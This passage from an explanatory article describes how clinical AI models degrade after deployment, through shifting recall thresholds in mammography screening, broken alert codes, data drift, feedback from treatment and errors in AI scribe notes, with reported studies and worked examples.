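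The researchers then connected the program to two London services for a silent trial over the winter of 2023–24, in which it scored 9,266 new screens. They had set each service's threshold using the historical images. After about two weeks, they found that the program's recall rate was far too high compared with the human reader's at both services, and they raised the thresholds.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
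|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, threshold from historical images | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC was 0.98 on both the historical and the new images. It does not depend on the recall threshold, so it can be this high even when the program's recall rate is two to three times the human reader's. Suppose a program scores 1,000 women from 0 to 100, and a service recalls everyone at 50 or above. On the old machines, 59 women reach 50. A new machine adds 8 points to every score, so another 60 women, who would previously have scored between 42 and 49, also reach 50. The recall rate rises from 5.9% to 11.9%. The ranking has not changed, and raising the threshold to 58 would bring the recall rate back to 5.9%.

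The remedy is less simple when a service uses both old and new machines. A healthy woman scanned on a new machine may score higher than a woman with cancer scanned on an old one, so no single threshold suits both machines. Mia therefore needed a separate threshold for each software version.

In London, resetting the threshold worked well at one service and poorly at the other. Kelly and colleagues wanted the program to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The gap fell from 7.5 points to 2.0 at Service 1, just meeting the target, but only from 7.0 to 5.3 at Service 2. If the program had been in use, its extra recalls would have gone to the senior readers who settle disagreements, and Service 2 would still have had many extra recalls.

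The steady AUC is also weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis counted only cancers confirmed within three months, nearly all of which human readers had spotted. If the program flagged a tumour that both readers overlooked, the analysis recorded a false alarm. Longer follow-up can change the results greatly. In the historical data, the program's sensitivity was 91% for cancers found at screening, but 54% when later cancers were included. The new data also contained only 73 cancers. The AUC therefore makes a large decline in ranking performance unlikely, but the analysis could have failed to detect a modest one, especially for cancers that humans miss.

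Kelly and colleagues name several causes for the shift, including differences between X-ray machines. In the historical images, the program recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those screened on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The Selenia Dimensions also caused problems in Aberdeen, with a different company's AI. Fewer than 5,000 of the historical screens came from the newer machine, so the thresholds mainly reflected the old one. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, particularly at Service 2, which widened the gap without any change in the program. The proportion of women with cancer also differed between the first weeks of the trial and the later ones.

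A change of equipment shows up as a sudden rise or fall in the recall rate on the date of the installation or upgrade, and is clearest when the rate is plotted separately for each machine. A radiologist looking at one mammogram is unlikely to notice it. The engineers who maintain the machines know the date and the screening service's data staff hold the recall figures, so the two groups need to share what they have.

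### Codes that stop matching

Abrupt changes in patient-record systems often affect the codes for drugs, tests and diagnoses. Wright and colleagues traced one failure at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to a code change. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid gland, so the hospital's record system reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year. The rule identified these patients by the system's internal code for amiodarone, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

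Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the rule still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but they would not have been due a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no visible effect for the first twelve months. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as old patients came off the drug and new ones took their place. Someone looking only at a graph could easily have concluded that doctors were prescribing less amiodarone.

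The fault lasted more than three years. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the reminder to colleagues when it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital corrected the rule the next day. By then the system had issued 23,519 reminders. The researchers estimated that it should have issued about 33,300.

That discovery prompted the team to graph all 201 active alerts and inspect the results by eye. They found that a reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts law requires had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds had continued normally. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one for the child's sex and the other for whether the child smoked. Neither specified a value to match, so the rule could never be true. The researchers estimate that about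 177,000 alerts failed to appear over 850 days. Far fewer children were affected, since the same reminder can appear every time someone opens a chart.

The hospital had trouble working out what had happened. Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule, but the log had no entry for this one, and the software's automatic log was faulty. The team eventually had to restore old backup tapes to compare the rule before and after the change.

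By contrast, users quickly reported faults that produced too many alerts. After one software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions that he have a mammogram and a cholesterol test, and many users reported the problem immediately. In another case, a drug-classification service restarted with a fault and began to report that no drug belonged to the class that includes aspirin. Doctors then saw reminders to prescribe such drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. Complaints came in almost at once, though finding the cause took several weeks.

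A new form of an old drug can also stop an alert from appearing. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the way a patient takes a drug. One health organisation had an alert for smokers who were not receiving any medicine to help them quit. The alert's list of such medicines included varenicline, which at the time came only as a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. Because the list was based on ingredients, it automatically included the spray, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used varenicline only for dry eyes. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

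Several organisations made the same kind of mistake with timolol. It is a beta-blocker, a class of drugs that protect the heart, but many patients take it as eye drops for glaucoma. Alerts that should have suggested a beta-blocker for heart patients did not appear if the patient was using the drops. Alerts that fired wrongly were again easier to notice. Doctors who were told to monitor blood levels of cyclosporine in patients using it for dry eyes typed replies such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", and the hospital fixed the rule.

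It is hard to say how common these faults are. Of 29 senior hospital information officers surveyed by Wright and colleagues, 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 18 said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. User reports were the most common means of discovery, at 24 of the 29 sites. Since users mostly report alerts they can see, the survey probably undercounts silent malfunctions. Wright, Ai and colleagues later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with updated codes and software upgrades (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018).

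All of these alerts were simple rules without machine learning. A trained model depends on the same codes, but its failures may be harder to spot. Suppose a laboratory buys a new analyser for lactate, one of the blood tests used in suspected sepsis, and gives the test a new code. A rule that looks for the old code stops triggering alerts. A sepsis model finds no lactate result and, depending on how its developers handled missing values, may fill in a normal one. The sickest patients then get scores that are too low but still look valid. The QRISK2 calculator failed in much the same way.

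When a code breaks, the number of alerts falls or the share of patients missing an input suddenly rises. IT and pharmacy staff can see either change if they keep count. A clinician would suspect a problem only if they knew how often the alert should appear.

### New versions of the model

Vendors also replace models with new versions. The cleanest way to see what a new version changes is to run the old and new versions on the same stored images, because any difference in their results must then come from the software.

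In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial program that rates mammograms from 1 to 10. They ran both versions on 117,709 screening exams from Norway's national programme. The AUC rose from 0.908 with the old version to 0.928 with the new one. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the old version gave the top score to 87.1% and the new version to 93.5%, or 47 more.

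The result was different for interval cancers, which appear between screens in women whose last screen seemed clear. The old version gave the top score to 90 of these 200 women, and the new version gave it to 89. Almost all of the measured improvement was therefore in cancers that the radiologists had caught anyway. A service that bought the program mainly to catch cancers its readers miss would have gained little from the upgrade, and could not have learned this from the higher AUC.

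An update can also leave performance nearly unchanged. Two successive versions of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, another program for mammograms, had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on 600 difficult cases that the NHS uses to assess its human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Such tests are quick because the answers are already known, but they use a fixed set of cases, so they cannot show whether the new version suits a particular hospital's machines and patients.

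Even a better version of the AI can cause problems if a hospital keeps its old threshold. If version 2 generally gives higher scores than version 1, the recall rate rises on the day of the update, much as it did in Aberdeen. A hospital that updates its X-ray machines and its AI in the same month will struggle to tell which update caused a change in the recall rate. Larsen and colleagues' method would show which, but only if the hospital has kept its old images and can still run the old version of the AI.

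Such updates are likely to become more frequent as regulators relax the rules on locked models. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), manufacturers in the US and Europe that want to update a model without new approval must set up quality monitoring in real use.

A new software version changes the version number and abruptly shifts the distribution of scores on the same day. The vendor knows when this happened, and so do the hospital's imaging IT staff if the vendor tells them or if they record the version number with each result.

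### Three kinds of gradual change

Patients, diseases and treatments change more slowly than software, and no release note records when they change. Statisticians call this drift and classify it by which part of the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Here x is a patient's inputs, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and y is the outcome, such as sepsis or death. P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is among the hospital's patients. P(y) is the share of patients who have the outcome. P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with particular inputs, which a risk score is meant to estimate.

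In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital closes its maternity unit, so its average patient is older. A 75-year-old with a given set of test results is still at the same risk, so the model is as accurate for such patients as it was before, although its hospital-wide performance figures will change. Epic's sepsis model had a lower AUC among the oldest patients at Tufts Medicine than among all patients. If a hospital like Tufts lost its younger patients, the model's overall AUC would fall, even though it worked as well as before for those who remained.

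Individual predictions become less trustworthy when new patients are unlike those the model learned from. If a hospital opened a kidney unit, and the training data had included hardly any patients on dialysis, the model would have little basis for estimating how their unusual blood results relate to risk. This kind of change, called covariate shift, shows up in the model's inputs, such as the average age or the number of patients from each ward. An analyst can see it within days, without waiting for diagnoses, and statistical tests can help separate it from ordinary variation.

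In **label shift**, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, meaning the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Influenza, for example, is much more common in January than in May, but its symptoms are similar. A model's sensitivity and specificity therefore remain stable, but its predicted risks become wrong.

Suppose a combination of fever and cough is ten times as common in patients with influenza as in those without it. In January, 10% of patients have influenza, so the odds before considering symptoms are 1 to 9. The symptoms multiply the odds by ten, giving 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%. In May, only 2% of patients have influenza, so the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 10 to 49, or a probability of 17%. A model fitted in January would still estimate 53% in May, about three times the true risk. The laboratory that confirms the infections can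 see the fall in influenza first, in the share of tests that come back positive.

The terms also overlap in this example. When the prevalence of the disease, P(y), changes but its symptoms don't, the probability of disease given those symptoms, P(y|x), changes as well, here from 53% to 17%. An analyst who knows only that the predictions are too high can't tell whether the disease has become rarer or the inputs now mean something different.

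The second possibility is **concept drift**, in which the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(y|x), changes. In mid-2020, for example, doctors learned that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen. A patient admitted that autumn might have had the same age, oxygen level and blood results as one admitted in March, but a better chance of surviving. A model fitted to the March patients would have overestimated the later patient's risk of death.

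Changes in routine can have the same effect without any new treatment. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders to help predict sepsis. If a hospital began giving antibiotics to every patient before a common operation, many more orders would come from patients nobody was worried about. The orders would look the same in the data but be a much weaker sign of sepsis. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* similarly lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflow and hospital policy among the causes of faulty alerts. Redefining the disease also causes concept drift, because P(y|x) changes when the same patients are classified differently.

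Concept drift cannot be reliably detected from a model's inputs alone. An analyst can find it only by comparing predicted and observed outcomes among patients with similar inputs, which means waiting for the diagnoses. The doctors and nurses who introduced the treatment or policy that caused the drift know about the change from the first day, but they may not know that a model depended on the previous practice.

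Real changes seldom fit one category. The London screening services had new machines, which changed the inputs, and a different proportion of women with cancer, which changed P(y). The human readers had also become more specific. Because their decisions determine which women get a biopsy, this could have affected which cancers were recorded as labels.

### When the risks are wrong and the ranking is right

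Label shift and concept drift often damage calibration before they damage the AUC. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an average predicted risk of 10%. If it is well calibrated, about 100 should have the event, but this year only 50 do. The AUC is the same as last year, so the model still ranks patients as well as it did then, but its predicted risks are on average about twice as high as they should be.

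A shortfall of this size is very unlikely to be chance. With 1,000 patients and a true average risk of 10%, the number of events would normally fall between about 80 and 120. On a ward with 100 patients, the same model would predict 10 events, and seeing 5 would be weak evidence of a problem, because a count that low would occur about one time in seventeen even if the model were well calibrated. A small hospital may have to combine many months of data before it can distinguish a real shortfall from chance.

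The harm depends on how clinicians use the predicted risk. Suppose they treat everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, but every prediction is twice the true risk, so a patient shown as 24% has a true risk of 12%. Every patient with a prediction between 20% and 40% then gets a treatment that the hospital's own rule would withhold. If the predictions were too low instead, some patients who needed the treatment would go without. A ward that uses the score only to decide whom to see first would hardly be affected, since the order is still right.

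The simplest correction is to halve every prediction, which lowers the average to 5% and the expected number of events to 50. Halving is crude, though, because no patient can then have a predicted risk above 50%. Statisticians usually adjust the odds instead, which lowers a prediction of 10% to about 5% but one of 90% only to about 81%. Neither method helps if the error differs between groups, for example if predictions are accurate for surgical patients but four times too high for everyone else.

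Before correcting the model, the hospital should find out why it recorded fewer events than the model predicted. A better treatment may have prevented some events, or the patients may be healthier in ways that the inputs don't capture. Some events may have happened at another hospital and never reached the record, in which case correcting the model would make accurate predictions inaccurate. Clinicians may also have acted on the model's warnings and prevented the events it predicted.

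Calibration drift leaves a growing gap between the sum of the predicted risks and the number of events. Anyone with both figures can see the gap, but usually only an analyst with access to the outcomes has them. If the model predicted two events among a doctor's 20 patients and only one occurred, the doctor would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

### How long a model lasts

Models decay at different rates. The sepsis score that Kopanitsa followed got worse within two years of launch. The threshold for Google's mammography program failed in the first two weeks, but the program ranked women as well in the winter of 2023–24 as on images from 2016, at least for the cancers that human readers found. It did so despite a pandemic, new X-ray machines and changes in how radiologists read during the intervening years.

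The difference may be partly due to the data each model uses. A tumour in a mammogram looks much the same from one decade to the next, whereas a sepsis score relies on orders, tests and charting habits that a hospital can change with a new policy. Two systems are too few to establish this explanation, and the larger loss of AUC in Kopanitsa's imaging-based tool than in the sepsis score counts against it.

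Kelly and colleagues expect that adjusting the threshold will be enough for moderate drift, but that large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the model. Their live test lasted about eight weeks, and they say a longer one is needed to be confident that the program is stable. Recall rates and case mix varied considerably from week to week during the trial. A service can notice a jump in recalls within a fortnight, but because fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, it may need many months to learn whether the program has started to miss tumours.

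## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

When a model predicts twice as many events as the hospital records, the model may have drifted or staff may have prevented half of the predicted events, and the totals alone can't show which. Feng and colleagues give the example of a system that warns that a patient's blood pressure is likely to fall dangerously within 30 minutes. Staff respond with fluids or drugs that raise it, and the pressure stays normal. The record can't show whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked, because nobody knows what would have happened to the patient without the warning. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective such a tool is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

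Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of some event, meaning that 40 of them would have it without treatment. The hospital treats everyone with a risk above 30%, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients have the event. An analyst who compares the 40 predicted events with the 20 real ones concludes that the model overpredicts twofold, and recalibrates it to 20%. Similar patients now fall below the treatment threshold, so nobody treats them, and 40 out of 100 have the event. If the analyst recalibrates again, the predictions return to 40% and treatment resumes. The hospital could alternate between treating and not treating such patients for years, with the latest data supporting each correction. Liley, Emerson and colleagues describe the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*: when a score already drives treatment,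 replacing it with an updated one leads to miscalibration.

Treatment also lowers the AUC. Suppose there are also 100 untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10%, of whom 10 have the event. If nobody received treatment, the AUC across all 200 patients would be 0.70. When the high-risk group is treated, the AUC falls to 0.60 because that group's outcomes are now closer to those of the low-risk group. Treatment reduces the number of events from 50 to 30 but makes the model look worse on both measures.

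### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

The reverse case is more dangerous because the model's performance figures look good. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure. The patient dies, and the prediction counts as correct. If this happened with every flagged patient, the model would appear never to raise a false alarm.

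*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a less obvious version. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

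Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When it gave all of them radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours lived for six months. Now that it withholds radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, only 20 of that group live that long. Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because tumour growth now better distinguishes the patients who survive from those who don't.

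The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simple setting in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristic used by the model each have only two possible values. Before using the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only the patients on one side of a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and AUC is the measure of accuracy. Under these conditions, the change in AUC shows whether the model helped, but only if we also know who got the treatment before and who gets it now.

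| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals meet the conditions exactly, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others before a model is introduced. The proof does not cover that situation. In numerical experiments within the simple setting, harmful models could have a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. I doubt a hospital could diagnose its own model from the table, but the table is a good reason to distrust a rising AUC.

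In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment neither helped nor harmed. A hospital that finds near-perfect calibration a year after launch should therefore check whether anyone acts on the predictions.

Doctors use predictions to limit treatment. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is probably futile. The accuracy of these scores doesn't show whether untreated patients would have benefited from treatment.

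### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

Retraining often helps against ordinary drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports a six-year simulation of emergency triage in which the average AUC was 0.893 with half-yearly retraining and 0.875 without it. Retraining becomes dangerous when the new data include outcomes that the model helped cause.

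Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this effect using records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, where about 10% of patients died. When their model wrongly predicted death, simulated clinicians could follow the prediction and withdraw treatment. If they did, the researchers changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died". They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

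One model began with a false-positive rate of 20%, wrongly flagging one in five survivors. The researchers reset its threshold after every update to keep the rate at 20%, but they had to use records that contained the false deaths. On clean test data, the rate kept rising while the AUC stayed stable. In another test, a model retrained every year did better than one that was never updated when the labels were clean, but worse when the labels were altered.

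The researchers call this a worst-case analysis. Of 1,000 such patients, about 100 would die and 900 would survive. A false-positive rate of 20% means 180 survivors would be wrongly flagged, and if all of them died for lack of treatment, deaths would rise from 100 to 280. A hospital would notice that increase regardless of the model's measured accuracy. The false-positive rate generally rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians trusted the model less. That is better for patients, but a small rise in deaths is also easier to miss.

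A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined which design choices make the damage worse. A threshold that maximised a common combination of sensitivity and PPV gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, led to a better AUC after the first few yearly updates. At a false-positive rate of 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple model because it was flexible enough to learn the false deaths. The most effective remedy tested on the hospital data was to leave every flagged patient out of the retraining data, but those are the patients a mortality model most needs to learn from.

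Correct predictions can also distort the data used to retrain a model. If a model correctly predicts a death and staff prevent it, the record shows a patient with alarming test results who survived, and the retrained model may learn that such results are fairly safe. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*. They divided intensive care records into ten periods, trained a model on one, changed between 5% and 75% of its correctly predicted deaths in the next period to survivals, and retrained it.

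The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), covers 130,000 admissions in New York and Boston. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The preprint reports a fall from 0.44 to 0.27 when only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths were changed to survival. Among 1,000 survivors, that would raise the number of false alarms from 560 to 730. The prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop, because the simulation also changed the outcome of 1% of correctly unflagged patients to death, to represent neglect, and performance fluctuated widely between periods.

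Locking a model doesn't fully solve the problem, because using it still changes the data that other models learn from. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a tool that predicts acute kidney injury, then built a new model to predict death from the resulting records. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. Many of the deaths in its training data had followed a kidney injury, so preventing the injury also removed the death from the records. The researchers suggest that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model's predictions, so that later developers know which outcomes those predictions could have affected.

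Evidence from one hospital suggests the damage is slower. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented the event, and a rate of 10% fit their observations best. In their simulations, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. The study is a conference poster from a single hospital, and the 10% estimate depends on judgements about what would have happened without the alert.

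Simulations can show that this kind of damage is possible and which choices make it worse, but not how often it happens. The researchers set how often clinicians follow the model and how often treatment works, and Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The researchers also know the true labels because they made the alterations, while a hospital has only the altered record.

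### Withholding some alerts at random

A silent trial before launch measures accuracy without interference, but it can't reveal feedback, which starts only when clinicians see the scores. To measure a model's accuracy after launch, a hospital needs some patients whose care the predictions did not affect. According to Feng and colleagues, the best statistical approach is to choose those patients at random and hide the predictions from their clinicians.

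Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and the hospital hides the alert for 100 of them. If the model is right, acting on an alert halves the risk, and nobody treats patients without an alert, about 40 of the 100 will have the event, compared with about 180 of the other 900, or 20%. The hospital can learn from this comparison both that the predictions are accurate and that acting on them halves the risk. But alerts would have prevented about 20 of the 40 events. In practice, hiding the alerts would lead to fewer than 20 extra events, because clinicians would spot some of these patients themselves. Hiding only ten alerts would harm fewer patients, but about four events would be too few to support firm conclusions. Clinicians would also have to know that some alerts are hidden, or they might take the absence of one as reassurance.

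The ethical objection is that the hospital would be withholding a warning it trusts from seriously ill people in order to collect statistics. Feng and colleagues say the ethics need examining and that hospital quality improvement usually allows only minor variations on standard care. Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinicians would not accept randomised decisions, because they would stop trusting a model that gave different answers for two similar patients.

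However, this objection assumes that the alert helps, and accuracy alone does not show that it does. In the radiotherapy example, the patients whose predictions the centre hid would have fared better. Until someone measures the alert's effect on patients, nobody knows which group is getting worse care, and those without an alert still get the care they would have had without the model. This reply is convincing for a new or untested model. It is much weaker once a good trial has shown that the alert saves lives, because a hospital would then struggle to justify hiding it from high-risk patients just to measure the model's accuracy more reliably.

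Randomising clinicians instead of patients avoids the problem of inconsistent alerts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomised trial, in which only some caregivers have access to the model and researchers compare outcomes between their patients and those of the other caregivers. The main drawback is the time a trial takes. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that randomised trials often take several years from design to publication, by which time the model may be out of date.

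### Modelling the treatment or following the patients

Another remedy is to build a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without treatment. For the 100 patients in the first example, it would predict a 20% risk with treatment and 40% without. The 20 events among treated patients would then match the 20% prediction, and the analyst would have no reason to recalibrate.

Both numbers are hard to learn from past records because doctors often choose whom to treat for reasons they don't write down, such as how ill someone looks. If they treat the sickest patients, those patients may do worse than the untreated ones even though the treatment helps. Statistical adjustment can correct for this only if the record contains the reasons, and Feng and colleagues add that continuous monitoring requires such assumptions to hold throughout. *Precision medicine in sepsis* gives the example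 of the AI Clinician, which estimated the best doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from past records. Mortality was lower when doctors' doses matched its suggestions, but that does not show that following the suggestions would improve survival. The article recommends testing any such advice in randomised comparisons, so a hospital that models the treatment effect may still need to run a trial.

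A hospital can also track patient outcomes, such as deaths, complications and length of stay, instead of relying on accuracy figures, which can miss problems. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model may stay accurate but stop helping because alerts no longer lead to action. Its accuracy may also fall without harming anyone if clinicians override the predictions that have become less useful.

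Outcome figures arrive late, though, and they have no comparison group. If deaths on a ward fall from 50 to 40 in the year after launch, the model may have caused the drop, but so may a new drug, extra nurses or a mild winter. The before-and-after study of sepsis alerts in two children's emergency departments had the same weakness. A control chart can flag a change in outcomes but can't identify its cause. Fosset and colleagues therefore treat outcome tracking as a warning system, and call for a formal study when a hospital needs to know whether the model caused the change.

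## Errors in notes, summaries and answers written by language models

AI scribes are programs that draft the note from the audio of a consultation, and the clinician is supposed to check and sign it. Unlike a risk score, a draft has no probability attached, so nobody can set a threshold or calculate an AUC. A later diagnosis won't show whether the patient mentioned a symptom, and the only full record of what she said is the recording, if anyone kept it.

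Some scribe errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch draft in which pantoprazole, a drug for stomach acid, appeared as "plantenzorg", which means plant care. The same clinic once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's draft, after the patient mentioned having had cancer. That error is harder to notice because the sentence would be ordinary in an oncologist's note.

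### Three errors in one note

Suppose a 58-year-old woman sees her GP about a cough that has lasted three weeks. She says that she has lost weight without trying, that penicillin gives her a rash, and that her husband has asthma. The GP listens to her chest, which is clear, and orders an X-ray, but doesn't measure her blood pressure. The scribe drafts this note:

> 58-year-old woman with a three-week cough. History of asthma. Allergic to penicillin (rash). Chest clear, blood pressure 128/76. Plan: chest X-ray.

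Nobody measured the patient's blood pressure, so the reading in the note is an invention, often called a hallucination. The asthma is a misattribution, because it came up in the conversation but it is her husband who has it. Leaving out the weight loss is an omission, and probably the most serious of these errors, since weight loss with a persistent cough can be a sign of cancer.

The GP may see "128/76" and remember that she never took a reading, but nothing in the note shows that the weight loss was left out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that to find an omission, a clinician has to reconstruct the visit from memory, which brings back some of the work the scribe was meant to save. The evidence that omissions are harder to catch is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with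 planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

A later reader who wasn't in the room is unlikely to find any of the three errors. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University points out in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that staff reuse notes for insurance claims, medication checks and future visits. The husband's asthma could therefore stay in the woman's record for years.

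### How often scribes get it wrong

In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts it wrote for them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the checked drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included material in 9.3%. Most errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Examples include a wrong dose in the treatment plan and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the doctor had not proposed it.

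If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, the scribe produced about 400 potentially dangerous drafts in two months. This is a rough estimate, because the physicians were volunteers and most of them checked fewer notes than they had agreed to. They also worked from memory, so they could not report a missing detail that they had forgotten too. According to the vendor's data on 960 of the notes, physicians left 14.9% of those unedited. Some of those drafts presumably needed no changes, so the figure doesn't show how many errors reached the record.

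Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked notes against transcripts. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for errors, and two models from different companies tried to refute each one it considered important. At least one error survived in 177 notes, or 31.3%. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But both clinicians also accepted every model-rejected error mixed into their samples, so they may tend to agree with any error flagged to them.

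Many of the errors could change a patient's treatment. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In a telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but the note described a rash under "physical examination". Other errors might not arise in a hospital. The scribes had no patient records, so they made up names, sexes and dates that a hospital system would often supply. Without those errors, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

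Published error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports errors in 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) in simulated medication histories. Fox and colleagues cite a larger study, with ties to a vendor, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if a note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination.

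Overall quality ratings can also hide errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care. All six omitted information at least once, but the evaluators still rated every product's notes good or excellent.

Notes written by people contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. They also cite a test of eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers, in which raters who didn't know who wrote each note scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. A hospital deciding whether to keep an AI scribe needs to compare its error rate with that of the notes it replaces.

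### Exam results and results in use

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* notes that language models have passed medical licensing exams and beaten doctors on difficult diagnostic problems. But exam questions supply the relevant facts, and a patient may not know which facts those are.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding in the brain. Participants used either a language model or their usual sources, such as a web search, to work out what was wrong and what to do. *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (Newsmax, 2026), a Reuters story, gives the results.

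| | Models alone, given the scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Even when tested without users, the models were far worse at deciding what to do than at naming the condition, so an exam on diagnosis alone would have overstated how useful they were.

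In one case, two participants described the same brain bleed in slightly different words. The one who reported the "worst headache ever" got advice to go to hospital, and the one who reported a "terrible" headache got advice to lie down in a dark room. The researchers attributed about half of the mistakes to users, who often gave incomplete information. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the models' replies also mixed good and bad suggestions, which made it hard to pick the right one.

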